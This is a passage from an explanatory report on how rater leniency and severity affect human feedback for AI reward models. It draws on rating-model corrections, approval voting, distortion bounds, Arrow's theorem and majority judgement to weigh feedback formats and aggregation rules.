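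Unlike standardising, the model can use raters who scored different numbers of answers, provided their answers overlap. It also allows moving from 4 to 5 to be harder than moving from 3 to 4. But in this form every rater has the same steps, and ρ can only shift all of a rater's scores up or down. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater separate steps, which lets the model detect when a rater tends to use the middle of the scale. For such a rater, the steps to the highest and lowest scores are far from the centre.

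They applied this version to OpenAI's ratings, which covered summaries from 19 sources. Most sources were language models, but one was a set of human-written summaries and another used an article's first three sentences. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, number 10, also stood out for using the middle of the scale.

The correction changed the ranking. On raw averages, T5 came first among the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters had scored them.

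There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every model's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source of summaries because they could not estimate a joint version. Each rater's severity could therefore differ between sources, which makes it hard to put the 19 results on one scale. The researchers call their study a proof of concept, and its method for finding unusual raters, such as number 10, is more convincing than its evidence about which summariser was best.

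### Partial pooling

A developer who has only four ratings from someone should be cautious about calling that person lenient. Partial pooling builds this caution into the correction. It estimates each rater's average as a compromise between that rater's own scores and the group's:

estimate = group average + w × (rater's average − group average),

w = variance between raters / (variance between raters + variance within a rater / number of ratings).

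Suppose raters receive answers at random, the group average is 60, and one rater's average is 70. The variance is 100 between raters and 400 within a single rater's scores.

| Ratings from this rater | Weight w | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 62 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 65 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 69 |

With four ratings, the developer would subtract 5 points from the rater's scores instead of 10. With 36, it would subtract 9. Statisticians call this pull towards the group average shrinkage. It introduces some error for raters who really are unusual, but leads to fewer false corrections of raters whose first few scores were high or low by chance.

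Raj's PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) applies this idea to both baseline and stretch. It first trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons. It then fits a line for each rater that converts the reward model's scores into that person's own, and finally pulls each line towards the average line. Because people in PRISM wrote their own prompts and so rated few of the same answers, PEBS uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for merit.

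That stand-in is rough, since the reward model picked the answer a new person preferred in only 64% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If the model overrates the answers someone received, PEBS will treat that person as a harsh rater.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in PRISM by predicting scores he had left out when fitting it. The error below is a root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

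| Method | Error on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Reward model without adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.6% compared with using one line for everyone. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%, so most of the improvement came from adjusting to individual raters at all. Adjusting only the baseline reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for adjusting only the stretch.

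Shrinkage helps most when ratings are scarce. Fitting a separate line to each person's ratings took about 20 ratings per person to do as well as fitting one line for everyone, while PEBS did better than the single line with only five. With around three ratings, PEBS did worse than the single line. Raj therefore recommends waiting until a person has given at least five ratings before using PEBS, but few chatbot users give that many thumbs ratings.

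The gain held in harder tests but was smaller. It was 7.6% when Raj predicted later scores from earlier ones and 5.9% when he left out whole conversations. Another method, P-GenRM, which sorts people into types, achieved 8.1% in the second test. On the harm scores in PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.7%.

But the method barely helped on the five-point comparisons in MultiPref, where the gain was 0.5% instead of the 18% Raj's formula predicted. He attributes this to the method's assumption that scores vary continuously in a bell curve around an average, when a five-point scale has only a few separate labels. This is a serious limit for developers because short scales are common.

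PEBS also leaves the order of answers unchanged when a rater's line slopes upwards, because a higher score from the reward model then always becomes a higher predicted rating. PEBS and the single line therefore picked the preferred answer equally often (68.3% of the time). The benefits of PEBS are limited to the size of the scores, which can still matter in training.

Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. People with unusual standards and few ratings are most at risk, because PEBS pulls their estimates furthest towards the average. Raj recommends checking whether these people come disproportionately from under-represented groups.

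### What a correction can wrongly remove

Suppose a nurse rates answers to medical questions and gives an average score of 40, while other raters average 70. She may be a harsh marker, she may have noticed dangerous doses that the others missed, or she may have received worse answers.

Shared answers can rule out the last explanation but can't distinguish between the other two. A severity model would estimate that the nurse is harsh and raise her scores, even if those low scores were a warning about the answers. The developer can check which topics she scores low. If she is equally hard on travel tips and drug advice, she probably has a general habit of scoring harshly, but if she is hard only on drug advice, someone should read those answers before adjusting anything.

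Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the same rater's severity varied between summarisers, which suggests that severity is not one fixed trait, although many of their estimates came from small samples. Raj concludes that the differences in stretch between people in PRISM mostly reflect differences in values rather than noise in their ratings.

This is acceptable for PEBS because it is meant to predict each person's ratings, so it keeps the differences between people. A developer who wants a single score for an answer's quality would use the same estimates to remove those differences. Raj's results support using the estimates to predict individual ratings, but they do not show that removing the differences would bring scores closer to the answers' actual quality.

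More flexible models can represent several viewpoints at once. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues use an item response model that gives each text several hidden qualities instead of one. Their approach treats disagreement between annotators as worth keeping. In such a model, a rater who gives low scores because of tone need not be classed as a severe judge of accuracy.

Work on LLM judges supports the same distinction. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) found that in language tasks, judges measured the same thing as people but used the scale differently, and they recommend rescaling the judge's scores in such cases. In image tasks, they found that judges measured something different from what people measured, which rescaling cannot fix.

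### When leniency counts as error

Whether a developer should correct leniency depends on why it asked people for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn either a fact or what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, they are a representative group with some right to decide how the system behaves.

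Coyne does not discuss leniency, but his distinctions have clear implications for it. The example tasks in the table are his.

| Role | Example task | What an unusually lenient rater means | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | a departure from the designers' standard | correct towards the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | Is the advice on a medicine's dose correct? | a bias in a measurement | correct, using cases with known answers |
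| Evidence about preferences | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | part of the spread of opinion being measured | keep, apart from careless use of the scale |
| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won a disputed election? | part of that person's say in the decision | keep, unless fairness requires a change |

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the whole group of raters were more lenient than the researchers, correcting each rater towards the group average would make the raters agree with one another but leave them all too lenient by the project's standard.

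The third row calls for the opposite approach. If 30 people in a representative group of 100 find a lyric offensive, that 30% is what the ratings are meant to measure, and a correction that gave everyone the same rate of taking offence would change it. Coyne advises against using agreement coefficients to validate such ratings, since there is no reason to expect a varied population to agree.

Correction is less straightforward when a rating counts because of the rater's authority. Changing a representative's label because she approves too often looks like tampering with a ballot. But numerical scores can give people unequal influence. In the earlier example, the extreme rater's scores ranged over 60 points and the central rater's over 12, so the extreme rater had five times as much effect on the difference between two answers' averages. Rescaling both raters' scores to the same range could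 give them an equal say.

Developers often leave the rater's role unclear. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's instructions told annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harm to apply. Some annotators may have followed company policy, others their own views, and others their community's. The same lenient label would then be an error from one person and useful evidence from another, so no single correction could suit both.

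Coyne proposes separating qualities such as accuracy, style and offensiveness, and collecting and combining the ratings of each in its own way. A developer could then correct leniency about facts while preserving leniency about offence. This approach costs more, and designers would still have to decide how much each quality counts. They would also have to decide which role fits a contested quality such as harm, and people who disagree about whether harm is objective will disagree about that choice.

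### Rubrics and labelled scale points

When leniency is an error, preventing it with a written rubric may be better than correcting it later. OpenAI's rubric for summaries limited the accuracy score to 5 out of 7 for any summary with an unsupported statement, however small. It reserved a coherence score of 4 for summaries whose mistakes or confusing phrasing made them "a bit hard to understand".

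The rule for accuracy tells raters what to look for, but each rater has to decide what counts as "a bit hard". Agreement was higher for accuracy (weighted kappa of 0.50) than for coherence (0.31). The wording may have contributed, but accuracy could also be easier to judge. The coherence rubric described only scores of 1, 4 and 7, so a rater hesitating between 5 and 6 had no guidance. Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe despite their training and the written rubric.

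Another approach ties each point on the scale to a familiar comparison. *Particip-AI* (2024) surveyed people about possible uses of AI, and its scale compared a slight benefit to a free meal and a very large one to saving a life. The scale for harm ran from jaywalking through theft and arson to terrorism. These comparisons make two people less likely to use "very beneficial" for quite different amounts of benefit. But people can still disagree about how bad arson is, or about whether a chatbot's bad advice is more like theft or jaywalking.

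Reference points can also influence the judgement they are meant to clarify. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that numerical and written reference points significantly changed people's ratings of chatbot replies. The effect was stronger when people rated readability and coherence on the same screen than when they rated one quality at a time. If every rater sees the same example, their scores may agree more because the example has shifted them all in the same direction, and a higher agreement coefficient would not reveal this.

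Sharma, Vats and colleagues' final study replaced the 1-to-5 scale with three yes-or-no questions and a written definition of each quality. With this format, raters can't weigh evidence against effort in a single overall score, or favour the middle or extremes of a scale. But one question is whether answering requires "real thought", and two raters can still disagree about how much thought is enough.

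## What an approval vote says

Some elections use approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they approve of and the candidate with the most marks wins. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn made an influential case for this method in 1978, and voting theorists have argued ever since about what a mark means. The argument matters for thumbs ratings because raters also sort answers into two groups without saying why.

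In an approval vote, a voter who approves every candidate adds one vote to each and doesn't affect who wins. But a chatbot user rates only the answers she receives, so if she approves everything, all her approvals go to one chatbot.

### Two readings of a ballot

Suppose a voter approves of A and B but not C. She may like A and B equally and C less, a pattern theorists call dichotomous preferences. Or she may prefer A to B and B to C, and set her threshold for approval between B and C, as in the threshold model.

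A voter who ranks A first and B second has more than one sincere ballot. She can mark A alone or both A and B, since neither ballot leaves out a candidate she prefers to one she marked. Endriss notes in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* that a classic theorem about strategic voting doesn't directly apply to approval voting, because the theorem assumes that each ranking has only one sincere ballot.

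The method's main attraction is that similar candidates need not split the vote. *The Paradox of Grading Systems* (Brams and Potthoff, 2015) gives the example of the 1912 US presidential election. Woodrow Wilson won with 41% of the vote, while Theodore Roosevelt, a former Republican president, took 27% and the Republican William Howard Taft took 24%. If Taft's supporters had also approved of Roosevelt, Roosevelt would have had 51% and won, unless Wilson had gained many extra approvals.

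Brams and Fishburn also proved stronger results, some of which hold only if voters have dichotomous preferences. One of these concerns the Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival in a two-way contest.

| Claim for approval voting | Does it need dichotomous preferences? |
|---|---|
| Supporters of similar candidates can back both | no |
| Each voter has a best ballot, whatever the others do | yes |
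| If everyone casts that ballot, the method elects a Condorcet winner | yes |

*Dichotomous Preferences* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) recounts a dispute over approval voting. Niemi showed in 1984 that it loses several of its attractive properties when voters' preferences depart even slightly from dichotomous. Brams and his colleagues replied that much of their work assumed only that voters could divide their ranking into approved and unapproved candidates.

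### One electorate, three winners

Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. Even if all five vote honestly and keep the same rankings, the winner of an approval vote depends on how far down their rankings they approve candidates.

| Ballots | Marks for A | Marks for B | Marks for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone marks one candidate | 3 | 0 | 2 | A |
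| Everyone marks two | 3 | 5 | 2 | B |
| The three mark everyone, the two mark only C | 3 | 3 | 5 | C |

A majority of three prefers A to each rival, so A is the Condorcet winner, yet any candidate can win under approval voting. Saari and Newenhizen (1988) call this indeterminacy in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*. They prove that the same sincere voters can produce every possible result, even when there is a Condorcet winner or stronger evidence of agreement.

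C can win only if at least two of A's three supporters mark everyone or no one. Either has the same effect on the result as not voting, and few people would go to a polling station to do that, which makes C's victory less alarming. But a rater who approves every answer out of habit does much the same thing.

The contest between A and B is a more realistic worry. If three of the five voters mark two candidates, A and B tie with three marks each, but if a fourth voter also marks two, B wins. In *Is approval voting an 'unmitigated evil'?* (1988), Saari and Newenhizen object that minor changes in voters' decisions can swing the result this way, letting small groups determine it.

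### Responsiveness as a merit

In *The responsiveness of approval voting*, Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988) accept that the same rankings can produce different winners but consider this a virtue. A ranking leaves out how strongly voters feel, and they can convey some of that by where they draw the line between the candidates they approve and those they don't.

We can test this by having the five voters score each candidate's merit. Each voter gives their favourite 0.9 and their last choice 0.1, and approves every candidate they score at 0.5 or above. If all five give B 0.8, they each approve two candidates and B wins. B also has the highest average merit (0.8, against 0.58 for A and 0.42 for C). If they all give B 0.2 instead, they approve only their favourites and A wins. The voters' rankings are the same in both cases, but approval voting picks the candidate with the highest average merit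 each time.

This works because all five voters use the same threshold. Suppose they put B at 0.8 but approve only candidates above 0.85. A then wins, although B's average merit is still much higher. Whether responsiveness is desirable therefore depends on why voters set their thresholds where they do. A threshold below B is informative if a voter chose it because B is nearly as good as A, but not if the voter is generally lenient. Readers of the ballot can't tell which reason applies. Averaging merit across voters also assumes that their numbers are comparable, which the next section examines.

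### What two grades rule out

Brams and Potthoff defend approval voting differently, by comparing two ways of picking a winner from grades. Suppose five raters score two answers from 0 to 2.

| Raters | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 2 | 0 |
| Three raters | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A has the higher average, but three of the five raters gave B the higher score. A developer who compares average scores would choose A, and one who counts how many raters scored each answer higher would choose B. Brams and Potthoff call this conflict the paradox of grading systems.

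With two grades, the option that more people approve of always wins the two-way contest too. Anyone who approves of both A and B adds one to each total, so if A has more approvals than B, more people must approve of A alone than of B alone.

To see how often the paradox occurs with more grades, Brams and Potthoff simulated elections in which voters gave grades at random. With three candidates and 25 voters, the two methods chose different sets of winners in 25% of elections with three grades, 31% with five and 34% with nine. These figures include elections where the two sets partly overlapped. Brams and Potthoff expect far fewer conflicts in real elections, because random grading makes all candidates equally good on average, which keeps the contests close.

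With two grades the methods agree, but partly because the ballots leave out information that could reveal a conflict. When each of our five voters marks two candidates, three mark A and B, and two mark C and B. B then beats A on the ballots by two votes to none, because the three voters who prefer A marked both. A third grade would have let those three show their preference.

Brams and Potthoff recommend approval voting for political contests, where voters have a strong incentive to exaggerate by using only the top and bottom grades. They say it may not be ideal for figure skating or wine tasting, where judges have little reason to exaggerate. A paid annotator with no stake in which answer wins is more like a wine judge than a voter, so the argument for two grades is weaker for AI ratings than for elections.

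### What it means not to approve

A voter who leaves a candidate unmarked may reject the candidate, be indifferent, or know nothing about them. An approval ballot records all three in the same way. *Choosing by Means of Approval-Preferential Voting* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2014) argues that not approving an option is different from disapproving of it. For ballots that allow both approval and disapproval, the paper favours a rule that Felsenthal discussed in 1989, which subtracts disapprovals from approvals.

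The table shows how this could change the verdict on two answers that 100 people rate.

| Answer | Approve | Disapprove | Neither | Approvals minus disapprovals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 55 | +35 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 5 | −5 |

B wins on approvals alone, even though half of the raters reject it. A wins once disapprovals count.

Researchers have proposed several such three-way ballots, which define the middle option differently. Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, describe "dis&approval voting", in which the third choice is neutrality. *Parameterized Complexity of Committee Elections with Dichotomous and Trichotomous Votes* describes ballots on which the third choice is to abstain. A rater who understands an answer and finds it mediocre might choose "neutral", while one who can't follow it might abstain. Telling these raters apart reliably would take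 a fourth option, such as "I can't judge this".

Subtraction also gives a score of 0 to an answer that nobody could judge, which ranks that answer above answer B. This may suit a committee that would rather try something unknown than something half its members dislike, but it would be a poor way to pick medical advice.

Even when a voter clearly disapproves of two options, the votes don't show which one the voter thinks is better. Camps and colleagues consider a committee of 100 members voting on proposals a and b.

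| Members | Approve of | Prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | a only | a |
| 35 | both | b |
| 40 | neither | b |

Sixty members approve of a and 35 approve of b, yet 75 prefer b to a. If these were ratings of two AI answers, a would have the higher approval rate and b would win 75% of pairwise comparisons, without any rater contradicting themselves. So when thumbs ratings and comparisons favor different answers, a developer can't assume that one of the two sets of ratings is faulty.

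Camps and colleagues discuss ballots that record both kinds of information by having voters rank the options and draw a bar between those they approve of and those they don't. The ballots alone don't settle which option should win. In an example with two proposals, 60 voters rank a above the bar, 65 rank b below it, and 75 rank b above a. Under the rule used in Swiss referendums, a would win because it is the only proposal with more approvals than disapprovals. Debian, a software project whose members vote on such ballots, treats the bar as an extra option, usually called "further discussion" or "none of the above". Then a beats the bar, the bar beats b, and b beats a. Debian's method resolves this cycle by dropping the smallest majority, that of a over the bar, so neither proposal passes.

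### How voters use approval ballots

Barbaro and Kurella tested how well the two readings fit real voters, using three surveys in which people rated candidates or parties and also said which they approved of. One covered 1,069 people in Grenoble during the French presidential election of 2017, and another 937 people at a regional election in Graz, Austria, in 2019. The third was an open online survey of 1,365 people during the French election of 2022.

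The researchers say that real data are unlikely to contain strictly dichotomous preferences, where ratings within each group are exactly equal, so they tested looser conditions.

| Share of voters who | Grenoble | Graz | France 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rated no unapproved option above an approved one | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| rated every approved option strictly higher than every unapproved one | 89% | 67% | 64% |
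| had ratings that varied less within the two groups than between them | 68% | 51% | 55% |

The paper's table swaps the labels on its top two rows, which must be a mistake because the stricter test can't be easier to pass.

In the top row, most voters approved of the options they rated highest, apart from ties, which supports the idea that people rank the options and approve those above a cutoff. The bottom row tests for something closer to two classes of options, and between half and two-thirds of voters pass that test. Barbaro and Kurella conclude that dichotomous preferences are an acceptable approximation.

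That conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers measure variation. For Graz, another way of splitting the same measure into its two parts raises the share from 51% to 76%, and a third lowers it to 6%. The researchers give reasons for preferring theirs, but a result that varies this much is weak evidence that half the voters see two classes. A separate test, which doesn't use approvals, checks whether a person's ratings fall more naturally into two clusters than into three or more. Two clusters fit best for 50–65% of people.

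The surveys also show how highly people rate an option before they approve it. Barbaro and Kurella placed each voter's threshold halfway between the lowest rating they gave an approved option and the highest they gave an unapproved one. The median threshold was about 65 on a 100-point scale in all three surveys, although individual thresholds varied widely. In the French surveys, about 90% of voters had a threshold above the middle of their own ratings. These voters use approval more to pick out favourites than to exclude the worst options. Because the thresholds come from people's own ratings, two voters with a threshold of 65 may still require different levels of merit.

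Labels on the scale affected the ratings, which bunched at the labelled points both in Grenoble and in the 2022 survey. In Grenoble, people marked a point on a line labelled "contre" (against) at one end, "indifférent" in the middle and "pour" (for) at the other. The 2022 survey used a slider with three emojis showing hostility, indifference and support. Since both scales marked the same three attitudes, we can't tell from comparing them how other labels would have changed the results.

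If someone skipped a candidate, the 2022 survey recorded a 50 on the slider, the same score as for deliberate indifference. When Barbaro and Kurella treated every 50 as missing, the share of voters who passed the bottom test in the table rose from 55% to 68%.

Indeterminacy did not cause an obvious problem in Grenoble, where Benoît Hamon received the most approvals and was also the Condorcet winner. Saari and Newenhizen proved which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, and one election can't show how often the approval winner is also the Condorcet winner.

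### Approval as endorsement

In *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, Rey and Maly (2023) warn researchers not to treat a ballot as a record of what a voter thinks. People may vote strategically, and even honest voters may be unable to work out exactly what they prefer. One response is to justify approval voting without assuming anything about the opinions behind the votes.

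Ceron and Gonzalez do this by letting voters submit any kind of ballot, including rankings and scores. They then impose three conditions on the method for choosing winners:

- If two separate groups of voters both choose a candidate, that candidate also wins when the groups merge, along with any others that both groups chose.
- The method favours no particular candidate or voter.
- Adding one voter never removes all the previous winners.

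They prove that any method meeting these conditions must convert each ballot into a list of endorsed candidates and elect whoever has the most endorsements. With two further conditions, which ensure that voters can counter each other's ballots and endorse as few candidates as they like, the method must be approval voting.

The third condition distinguishes approval voting from score voting more than the others do. Suppose A leads B by 11 approvals to 10. A new voter who approves only of B creates a tie, so A is still among the winners. But if those totals were points and the new voter gave B five and A none, A would lose outright.

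On this account, a mark for A means only "count me in support of A". That is enough for an election, which only has to produce a winner, but not for training a reward model to predict how good an answer is, because the theorem gives no reason to think that one person's endorsement reflects the same merit as another's.

### Approval above a stated threshold

A developer could instead tell everyone which threshold to use. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, calculate how much a voting rule can still lose when voters report only whether each candidate's value to them is above a common threshold. Each voter has one unit of value to divide among the candidates. The researchers measure the loss by distortion, which in the worst case is

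distortion = (total value of the best choice) / (total value of the rule's choice).

A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best choice. The researchers also study committees, but the results below are for a single winner.

Suppose voters mark every candidate worth at least 0.05 to them, and they all mark only A and B. A might be worth 0.05 to each voter and B 0.95, but the ballots would look the same if the values were reversed, so a rule that picks A could choose a candidate worth only one-nineteenth as much as B.

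More thresholds reduce this loss. With m candidates and t well-placed thresholds, Latifian and colleagues give a rule whose distortion is at most 2(2m)^(1/t). A rule that half the time picks a candidate at random can have distortion of at most 2m^(1/(t+1)). The table shows both bounds for 100 candidates.

| Thresholds | Labels | Highest distortion without randomness | Highest distortion with randomness |
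|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 400 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Moving from two labels to five improves the guarantee far more than moving from five to eight. A better rule provably could not improve the two-label guarantee much, because with one threshold and no randomness, the worst-case loss always grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates.

The threshold also can't be too high. If voters mark only candidates worth more than half of their total value, they may mark no one. The ballots then provide no information, so the rule could pick a candidate who is worth almost nothing to voters when another is worth nearly half of their total value, and the distortion has no upper limit.

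These results favour longer scales, whereas Brams and Potthoff favour two grades. Latifian and colleagues aim for the highest total value, while Brams and Potthoff aim to make the average and the two-way contests agree.

The guarantees describe the worst case, which may be rare. They also assume that voters know their values and apply the stated threshold exactly. An AI developer would have to state a threshold in words, such as "approve the answer if you would send it to a colleague without editing it". People would interpret such wording differently, and the distortion bounds don't cover those differences.

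### Each person's own threshold

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) treat each person's threshold for approval as part of that person's opinion and don't adjust it. They ask which options a society should accept, such as which answers a language model may give. Each voter approves a set of options and also judges how good every option is. The outcome can be any number of options, including none.

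They propose three reasons to exclude an option: too few people approve of it, accepting it would impose too much on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Counting approvals can identify only the first. For the second, they let a group block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. A group that makes up 30% of voters must prefer more than 70% of all options to the one it wants to block.

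Suppose ten people judge ten possible answers to a sensitive question. Seven approve of answer X. The other three disapprove, and all three rank the same eight answers above it. X has a 70% approval rate, but the three can block it because the eight answers they prefer make up 80% of the ten, which is more than 70%.

Now suppose one of the three is more lenient and approves of X, while still ranking it below those eight answers. She can no longer help block it. The other two could block X only if they preferred more than 80% of the answers to it, and they prefer exactly eight out of ten, so X passes. The result changed because her threshold for approval is lower, even though she ranks X the same as before.

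Dong and colleagues think this is correct because someone who consents to an option should not count as harmed by it. That makes sense when raters have a right to decide, as in Coyne's authority role. If they are only estimating whether an answer is accurate, the same shift would let one person's leniency override evidence. The method also requires everyone to compare all the options with each other, and ordinary thumbs ratings don't include those comparisons.

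### Choosing a feedback format for AI

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) apply voting theory to AI ratings in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They want a feedback format to be natural for people to give, informative about their preferences and values, and usable for training. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically would be natural and usable but would reveal nothing about their preferences. Open-ended comments would be natural and informative, but the researchers thought they would be hard to train on with 2024 methods.

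Their boldest suggestion is to let raters choose their own format. One person might approve or disapprove, another might compare two answers, and a third might write a comment or give a range, such as "between 7 and 9". A range would let a rater who is torn between two scores report both.

A language model would then use information about each person to translate their feedback into numerical ratings. In a separate step, the developer would use an explicit voting rule to combine the ratings, instead of letting the training process average them implicitly.

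This would make the choice of rule visible and open to criticism. A thumbs-up would still be ambiguous, because the translating model would have to decide whether a particular person's approval means a 6 or a 9. It could do this well only with other evidence of that person's threshold, such as their scores for similar answers. The proposal comes from a position paper that reports no experiment on whether such translations are accurate.

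Conitzer and colleagues also warn that raters may exaggerate. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest 3 would make the average 5, but a 0 would pull it down to 4, closer to the score the rater thinks is right. If the developer instead uses the median, the middle score, the result is 6 either way.

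## When grades from different people can be combined

Averaging several raters' scores assumes that a point means as much from one rater as from another. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison, and they face it when they add up how much a policy would benefit different people. In 1970 Amartya Sen set out a framework in which a planner ranks options using numbers that measure each person's well-being. D'Aspremont and Gevers built on it in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1976), which compared the information a planner needs for different ways of ranking options.

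### Shifting and stretching a scale

Suppose Fay and Gus score two answers, and a developer adds up their scores. We can rewrite a person's scores on another scale without changing the opinions they express, just as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

| Scale | Fay on A, B | Gus on A, B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 6, 4 | 3, 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Fay's scores shifted up by 3 | 9, 7 | 3, 6 | 12 | 13 |
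| Fay's scores doubled | 12, 8 | 3, 6 | 15 | 14 |
| Both people's scores doubled | 12, 8 | 6, 12 | 18 | 20 |

Shifting Fay's scale adds the same amount to both totals, so B still wins. Stretching only her scale gives her opinion more weight, and A wins. Adding the scores can therefore show which answer is better if everyone shares one unit, but not if we may stretch each person's scale separately.

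When every rater scores both answers, the winner doesn't change if one rater scores everything higher by a fixed amount, but it can change if one rater spreads scores over a wider range. If Fay scored only A and Gus scored only B, even a fixed difference between their scoring could change the winner.

A cautious developer might instead rank answers by the lowest score anyone gave, which makes B the winner in the first row. Lowering both of Fay's scores by 2 would make A the winner, so this rule works only if one person's 4 means more than another person's 3.

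### Arrow's theorem

Rankings avoid the problem of units, but combining them raises a different one. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. Balinski and Laraki, in *Judge*, give them as follows:

- People may submit any rankings they like.
- If everyone submits the same ranking, it becomes the collective ranking.
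- Adding or removing an option never changes the order of the others.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting doesn't always produce a consistent ranking, because the majority's preferences can form a cycle. If three raters rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Rules that avoid such circles can break the third condition. At the 1997 European Championships in men's figure skating, where officials combined the judges' rankings, Zagorodniuk was second and Candeloro third before Vlascenko skated. Vlascenko finished sixth, yet Zagorodniuk and Candeloro swapped places.

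Ranking answers by their median grade avoids both problems. Grades have a fixed order, so the ranking can't place A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each answer's median depends only on its own grades, so adding a new answer can't reorder the others.

This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because grades carry more information than rankings. If a rater gives A a 5 and B a 4, lowering B's grade to 1 leaves the rater's ranking the same but can change B's median grade. Lyon and Morreau add that grades show which positions in two people's rankings correspond, such as when one person's second-best answer gets the same grade as another's best. But this only works if the grades mean the same thing to both people.

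Sen showed that Arrow's problem remains even with numerical scores for each person's well-being, as long as the scores can't be compared between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer, comparable information the most promising way out. But according to Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, even when both levels and differences of well-being are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of concerns about distribution.

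### Majority judgement

Balinski and Laraki want elections to use grades instead of rankings, and they call their method majority judgement. A candidate's majority-grade is the median of the voters' grades, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of grades is even. If two candidates tie, we remove one copy of the majority-grade from each and compare their new majority-grades, repeating this until they differ.

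The table applies the method to two answers with five ratings each.

| Answer | Grades | Majority-grade | Majority-grade after removing one 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 5, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |

Answer A wins the tie-break. As with any median, exaggerating would not have helped the rater who gave B a 5.

Majority judgement also uses only the order of the labels, whereas a mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Balinski and Laraki doubt that ordinary scales have equal steps, because an extra point is usually harder to earn near the top. They cite Denmark's passing school grades of 2, 4, 7, 10 and 12 as an attempt to make the steps equal. The numbers seem to be spaced so that equal stretches of the scale contain equal shares of passing students, though this does not guarantee equal steps in merit.

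With only two labels, majority judgement ranks answers by their number of approvals. Balinski and Laraki accept this form of approval voting if approval has an absolute meaning, but they think two grades are too few.

Their method ignores who gave which grade. They prove that any ranking method must do this if it treats raters and options impartially, never produces cycles and never lets a new option reorder the others. This is an argument for pooling, but it also means that any method that corrects for each rater's leniency must break at least one of those conditions. Standardising, for example, divides a rater's scores by a spread that depends on all the answers the rater saw, so adding a third answer can reverse the order of the first two.

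### When most people prefer the loser

*Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (Kemm, 2023) describes 21 students choosing a school outing. Ten are enthusiastic, ten are the opposite and one is neutral. The grades below fit this description.

| Students | High ropes course | Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 enthusiastic | Cool! | Nice |
| 1 neutral | Ok | Nice |
| 10 unenthusiastic | Ok | Help, no! |

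Twenty of the 21 students prefer the ropes course to the zoo, but the zoo wins because its majority-grade is "Nice" and the ropes course's is "Ok". If one enthusiastic student had stayed home, the zoo's majority-grade would have dropped to "Help, no!" and the ropes course would have won. That student would have got the outing she preferred by not voting, which theorists call the no-show paradox.

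Balinski and Laraki reply that any method that avoids both circles and reorderings will sometimes reject an option that beats every rival in a two-way vote. They also prove that the no-show paradox can't occur if the extra voter clearly separates the two options, for example by giving the winner at least its majority-grade and the other option a lower grade. They say the paradox is less likely in a large electorate than a tie is in an ordinary election.

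That last defence is weaker for AI answers, which may have only three to five ratings each. Kemm recommends three grades, because Balinski and Laraki proved that the paradox can't occur with three. Both problems can arise even when everyone uses the grades in the same way.

### Do voters share a common language?

Balinski and Laraki require a common language of grades, in which each grade means the same thing to everyone. If we could stretch each voter's scale separately, Arrow's theorem would apply again. They consider the need for a common language the theorem's deepest lesson, because people who can't communicate can hardly agree.

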